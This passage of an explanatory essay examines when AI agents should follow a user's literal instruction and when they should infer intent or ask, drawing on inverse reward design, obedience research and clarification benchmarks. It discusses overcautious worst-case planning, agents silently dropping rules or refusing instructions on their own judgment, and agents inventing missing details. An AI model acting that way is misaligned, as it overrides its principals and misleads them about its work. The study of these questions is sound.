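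People also tend to state a preference when they want a change. A user who wants the usual spreadsheet can just write "send me the figures". Suppose only one in ten of the users who want a spreadsheet mentions a format, and one in ten of those names the wrong one. A mistaken "PDF" then appears in only 1 per cent of their requests, which brings the odds back to 5 to 1 in favour of the PDF. Strict ranking therefore handles ordinary slips fairly well.

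### Rules that outlive their reasons

A user may never discover that a standing instruction is out of date, whereas one who asked for the wrong format finds out on opening the file. Illingworth's research tool went on excluding everything but peer-reviewed work, and he observes that the only sign of such a rule is what is missing from the results. Colleagues kept emailing him papers that the tool should have found first, but for a while he took this as a flattering sign that he was well connected. He reports that even asking the tool to state its rules would not have exposed this one.

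An agent that weighed the evidence would treat the instruction as nearly conclusive on the day Illingworth gave it and as weaker later. How fast it weakens depends on the reason for it. A rule about peer review depends on where good research appears, which changed within months, but a rule never to share a home address with strangers is as good after ten years as on the first day. An agent that discounted instructions by age alone would be badly wrong about the address rule.

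This problem affects commercial contracts less because most of them end. The grower and the wholesaler have to agree on terms again each season, and either can bring up the delivery time then. A standing instruction to an AI usually has no end date and doesn't come up for renewal.

If the agent decides on its own that a rule is out of date and drops it without telling the user, a user who still wanted the rule is no better off than Illingworth was, because that mistake is just as hard to see. The agent would do better to keep following the rule and report the effect: "I left out 14 preprints this month because of your rule on peer review." The instruction still comes first, and the user has the information they need to change it.

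### Situations nobody had in mind

Suppose a company tells an agent to delete the oldest log files whenever a server's disk is 80 per cent full. An intruder then breaks in, and the oldest logs hold the only record of how. When the disk next reaches 80 per cent, the instruction plainly applies, and an agent that puts it first destroys the evidence.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied this problem in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), before people could direct AI agents in ordinary English. They considered robots that pursue a reward function, a formula that scores what the robot does. In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She writes the formula with only grass and dirt in mind. The robot later meets lava, which the formula does not penalise, and drives into it.

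Their remedy was to treat the formula as evidence of what Alice wants, and to read it in the context she wrote it for. They assumed that a designer is likelier to choose a formula the better it makes the robot behave, by her true goals, in the environment she has in mind:

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × E[w\*ᵀφ(ξ)])

Here w̃ is the set of weights Alice wrote down, w\* is the set that captures what she wants, and M̃ is the environment she designed for. The robot takes route ξ in that environment when it follows w̃, and φ(ξ) counts features of the route, such as squares of grass. The number β is higher for a designer who makes fewer mistakes.

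The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer w\* from w̃. Since M̃ contains no lava, a formula that penalises lava and one that ignores it lead to the same route there. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from Alice's choice of formula, though it learns a good deal about grass. It samples several sets of weights that Alice might have meant, plans for the worst of them and goes round the lava.

In simulations with 5 per cent lava, this method reliably avoided the lava as long as the robot could tell the types of terrain apart. It did less well when Alice's formula scored each square by a classifier's label, which could only be grass, dirt or target. The robot then had to find weights on its raw sensor readings that explained routes planned from those labels, and estimate how uncertain those weights were.

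The same reasoning applies to the log files. On every night the company had in mind, "delete the oldest logs" and "delete the oldest logs unless there has been a break-in" would have led to the same actions. The company would probably have written the shorter version whether or not it wanted logs kept after a break-in, so its words are almost no evidence about tonight. They multiply the odds by about 1, compared with 95 for the user's word in the first PDF calculation. That leaves the domain convention of preserving logs after a break-in, and the agent can look for another way to free up space. A court willing to read the instruction as a rule for routine nights could reach the same result under the consistency rule.

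Two follow-ups extended the idea. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) gives a more everyday example of an engineer who designs a self-driving car's formula for clear weather and never specifies that the car should slow down on a wet road. Its method lets designers write a separate formula for each environment and treats the formulas as evidence of one underlying goal. An agent could similarly read a user's instructions from several occasions together. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the true goal need not be among the formulas available to the designer. A user who picks a format from a menu may likewise want something the menu does not offer.

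A serious drawback of this approach is excessive caution. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot planning for the worst would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. Every task is new in some respect, so an agent that treated anything new as outside its instructions would soon have no instructions to follow. Their model of human error was also simple, and they wanted later work to allow for people who keep making the same kind of mistake. They expected follow-up questions to the designer to be an important next step.

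### Conventions that are not the user's to waive

Suppose a programmer debugging an online shop's checkout tells an agent to "log every field of every order". The shop's convention is never to write full card numbers to a log, because many employees and contractors can read the logs. The convention protects the customers, who are not part of the conversation.

This case depends on whether the programmer has the right to decide. Weighing the evidence of what the programmer meant more carefully does not help, because they may mean exactly what they typed, and an agent that was certain of this would still expose the customers by obeying.

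Contract law also has some obligations that express terms cannot override. Section 1-302 of the Code lets parties vary the effect of most of its provisions by agreement. But in the Nebraska Legislature's *Nebraska Uniform Commercial Code 1-302*, subsection (b) bars them from disclaiming the obligations of "good faith, diligence, reasonableness, and care" that the Code prescribes. They may still agree on the standards for measuring those obligations, unless the standards are manifestly unreasonable.

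The apple contract could therefore give the wholesaler one day to report rotten fruit, but a limit of ten minutes for 500 crates would probably fail. Under the official comment, which the D.C. Council reprints, a time limit is disregarded if it is so unreasonable that it amounts to removing every remedy. The drafters added that earlier dealings and trade usage are particularly important here. Although these rank below express terms, they can help define a duty that no express term may remove.

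However, subsection (b) mainly protects the parties from each other. The comment leaves the rights of third parties to other provisions, such as section 9-317. If a lender takes a claim over a borrower's property but doesn't complete the legal steps that make the claim good against outsiders, section 9-317 protects certain outsiders. The lender and borrower cannot remove that protection by agreeing to do so. This rule is a closer parallel to the customers' card numbers than subsection (b) is.

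The agent can usually do most of what the programmer wants. It can log every field, mask all but the last four digits of each card number, and tell the programmer about the masking. If the fault is in how the checkout handles card numbers, the programmer can reproduce it with test cards.

This exception needs limits, because almost every convention protects someone. The convention of testing only the functions that other programs call spares a user's colleagues some rewriting. If an agent refused an instruction to depart from this convention in order to protect them, it would be making a decision that belongs to the people running the project. The customers, by contrast, never authorised a programmer to take risks with their card details. An agent should consider how serious the harm is and whether the people who would suffer it have left the decision to its principal.

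### The case for following the words anyway

The slip and the break-in both seem to favour an agent that infers what its principal wants over one that simply obeys. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expressed this intuition mathematically in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). They observed that a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch it to manual by accident.

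Milli and colleagues modelled a person who gives a robot a series of orders. The person knows their own preferences but sometimes orders the wrong action. The robot estimates those preferences from all the orders so far and takes the action that best fits its estimate. The researchers proved that if the robot's model of the person is right, the best robot of this kind never does worse on average than one that obeys every order, and it can do better only by sometimes disobeying. The two behave identically only if the person never makes a mistake.

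The case for inference over obedience depends on the robot's model being right. In simulations where the model left out some of the things the person cared about, inference could do worse than plain obedience. In a small example from the proofs, a robot knows of two features that might matter, and three possible actions score −1, 0 and 1 on both. Whatever weights the robot gives the features, the middle action is never the single best choice. If the person orders it, the robot treats the order as a mistake, even if the person has a good reason that the model does not include.

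The agent with the sales figures could fail in the same way. If it compares formats only by how easy they are to edit and how well they handle numbers, it will always prefer a spreadsheet, and "PDF" will look like a mistake. But the user may want a PDF because the auditor accepts nothing else.

Milli and colleagues proposed a check for this problem. The robot obeys its first few orders, ten in their simulation, and tests whether its model of the person's preferences can explain them. If the robot often cannot find preferences that would justify an order, its model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. Including irrelevant features in the model did much less damage than leaving out relevant ones, and it made the robot more obedient. They concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them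 err on the side of obedience. Their main analysis treats decisions as independent, so it does not cover cases where a single order ruins all later outcomes.

Strict ranking also makes mistakes easier to correct. A user who types "PDF" by mistake and receives a PDF can see what happened and ask for a spreadsheet. But if the user meant "PDF" and an agent that weighs evidence sends a spreadsheet, the user doesn't know which words would have worked. The agent can recover if the user repeats the request, though the user then has to ask twice for something they said clearly the first time. With a mistake rate of 10 per cent, a second "PDF" turns odds of 2 to 1 against the user wanting a PDF into nearly 5 to 1 in favour, if the mistakes are independent.

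Nobody knows how often a particular user types the wrong format, yet the right answer depends on whether that rate is above or below 5 per cent. An agent that estimates 4 per cent on Monday and 6 per cent on Tuesday will send different files in response to the same words. Users can predict what an agent with a fixed ranking will do, and developers can test whether it does so.

The most important argument for always putting the explicit instruction first is that an AI might otherwise claim to know better than the user. Mowshowitz quotes a passage from OpenAI's Model Spec that warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because it replaces the person's judgment with its own. A model with badly chosen goals could defend almost any action by claiming that the user really wanted it, and the user would find this hard to refute. Under that rule, a departure from the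 words is at least a visible breach. But the same passage criticises models that follow instructions only literally, because they fail in cases that people did not anticipate. Both criticisms are much weaker if the model tells the user about its doubt and lets the user decide.

### When a question costs less than a guess

Asking a question is worthwhile when it costs less than the mistakes it prevents. If c is the cost of asking, p the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong and L the loss if it is, the agent should ask when

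c < p × L

This assumes the user's answer will tell the agent which file to send. With odds of 5 to 1 for the PDF, p, the chance that the PDF is wrong, is 1/6. If the user would lose 12 minutes to the wrong file, guessing wastes two minutes on average, and a one-minute question is worth asking. If the user could fix the mistake in three minutes, guessing wastes only 30 seconds on average, so the agent should send the PDF without asking.

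The best guess is the one with the lowest expected loss, which may not be the most likely one. Suppose the mistake rate is 10 per cent, so the odds are 2 to 1 in favour of a spreadsheet, but the file is going to a client and the spreadsheet has hidden columns of salaries. If wrongly sending the spreadsheet would cause ten hours of trouble, guessing "spreadsheet" loses 200 minutes on average. Guessing "PDF" loses only eight, and asking is better still because it takes one minute.

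Computer scientists have long applied this kind of reasoning to software that offers help. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) illustrated such principles with LookOut, a system for scheduling meetings. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) says that an ideal agent asks when the expected value of the answer outweighs the interruption, the delay and the user's loss of confidence in an agent that asks too much.

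The interruption can be the largest of these. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which developers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes during work on architecture or security. If a question takes up 15 minutes and the agent has a one in six chance of being wrong, a mistake has to waste more than 90 minutes to justify asking. A user who is still in the conversation can answer in seconds. Sometimes the agent can avoid the question by sending both files, but this doesn't work when the choice is between deleting a log and keeping it.

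In a survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57 per cent of developers wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65 per cent wanted them to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

Asking also improves results. Pu and colleagues removed one or two details from the instructions for tasks that agents could do. Claude Opus 4.5 had three attempts at each task in one set of 100. It succeeded at least once on all 100 with full instructions, on 47 with details missing, and on 78 when details were missing but it could question a simulated user. Models differed greatly in how often they asked. On coding tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81 per cent of runs and solved 22 more tasks out of 100 than without questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11 per cent of runs and did no better than without questions.

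Models can take into account how much a question burdens the user if someone tells them. Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 runs when its prompt described a user waiting to answer, and 124 when the prompt described a busy executive. It still got about two-thirds of the benefit with the 124 questions.

Without specific training, models often misjudge when and how to ask for clarification. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompting alone led models either to ask about every query or to ask questions too vague to recover the missing information. They proposed training a model with two rewards, one based on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer and the other on whether the query was ambiguous. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes earlier tests in which ten models asked too little, especially late in a conversation,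 and in which agents invented missing details instead of asking for them.

AI agents seem to do somewhat better in real use. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed about half a million sessions and found that Anthropic's coding agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The company cautions that the agent may still ask at the wrong moments.

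These results are limited evidence of how agents handle an explicit instruction that is wrong. Most of the tests remove information, which leaves a gap for the agent to notice, whereas a wrong instruction such as "send me the PDF" looks complete. Pu and colleagues found a hint of this difficulty. Replacing a detail with vague wording, such as "the file", could be harder for agents than deleting it, because they often made a confident but wrong assumption. Agents also can't rely on spotting words that clash. When Yang and colleagues tried a simple detector that looked for opposing words in a user's stored memories, it found only 18 per cent of the conflicts.

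The timing of clarification also matters. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents missing information at set points in a task. When the missing detail was what to produce, agents on one benchmark succeeded 78 per cent of the time if they learned it a tenth of the way through, 50 per cent at three-tenths, and 39 per cent at seven-tenths, which was no better than never learning it. Learning which data to use helped until about halfway. When the models could choose whether and when to ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of sessions, on average 43 per cent of the way through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

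Those models are about a year old, but *SWE-Clar* (2026) suggests the same with newer ones. It compared agents that asked all their questions before writing any code with agents that could keep asking as they worked. GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded on 30 of 100 tasks only when it asked all its questions first, and on seven only when it could keep asking. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 29 and three.

An agent can ask about a doubtful word or an old standing instruction at the start, but it can ask about a break-in only after one has happened. The agent looking after the server should stop deleting logs while it waits for the answer.
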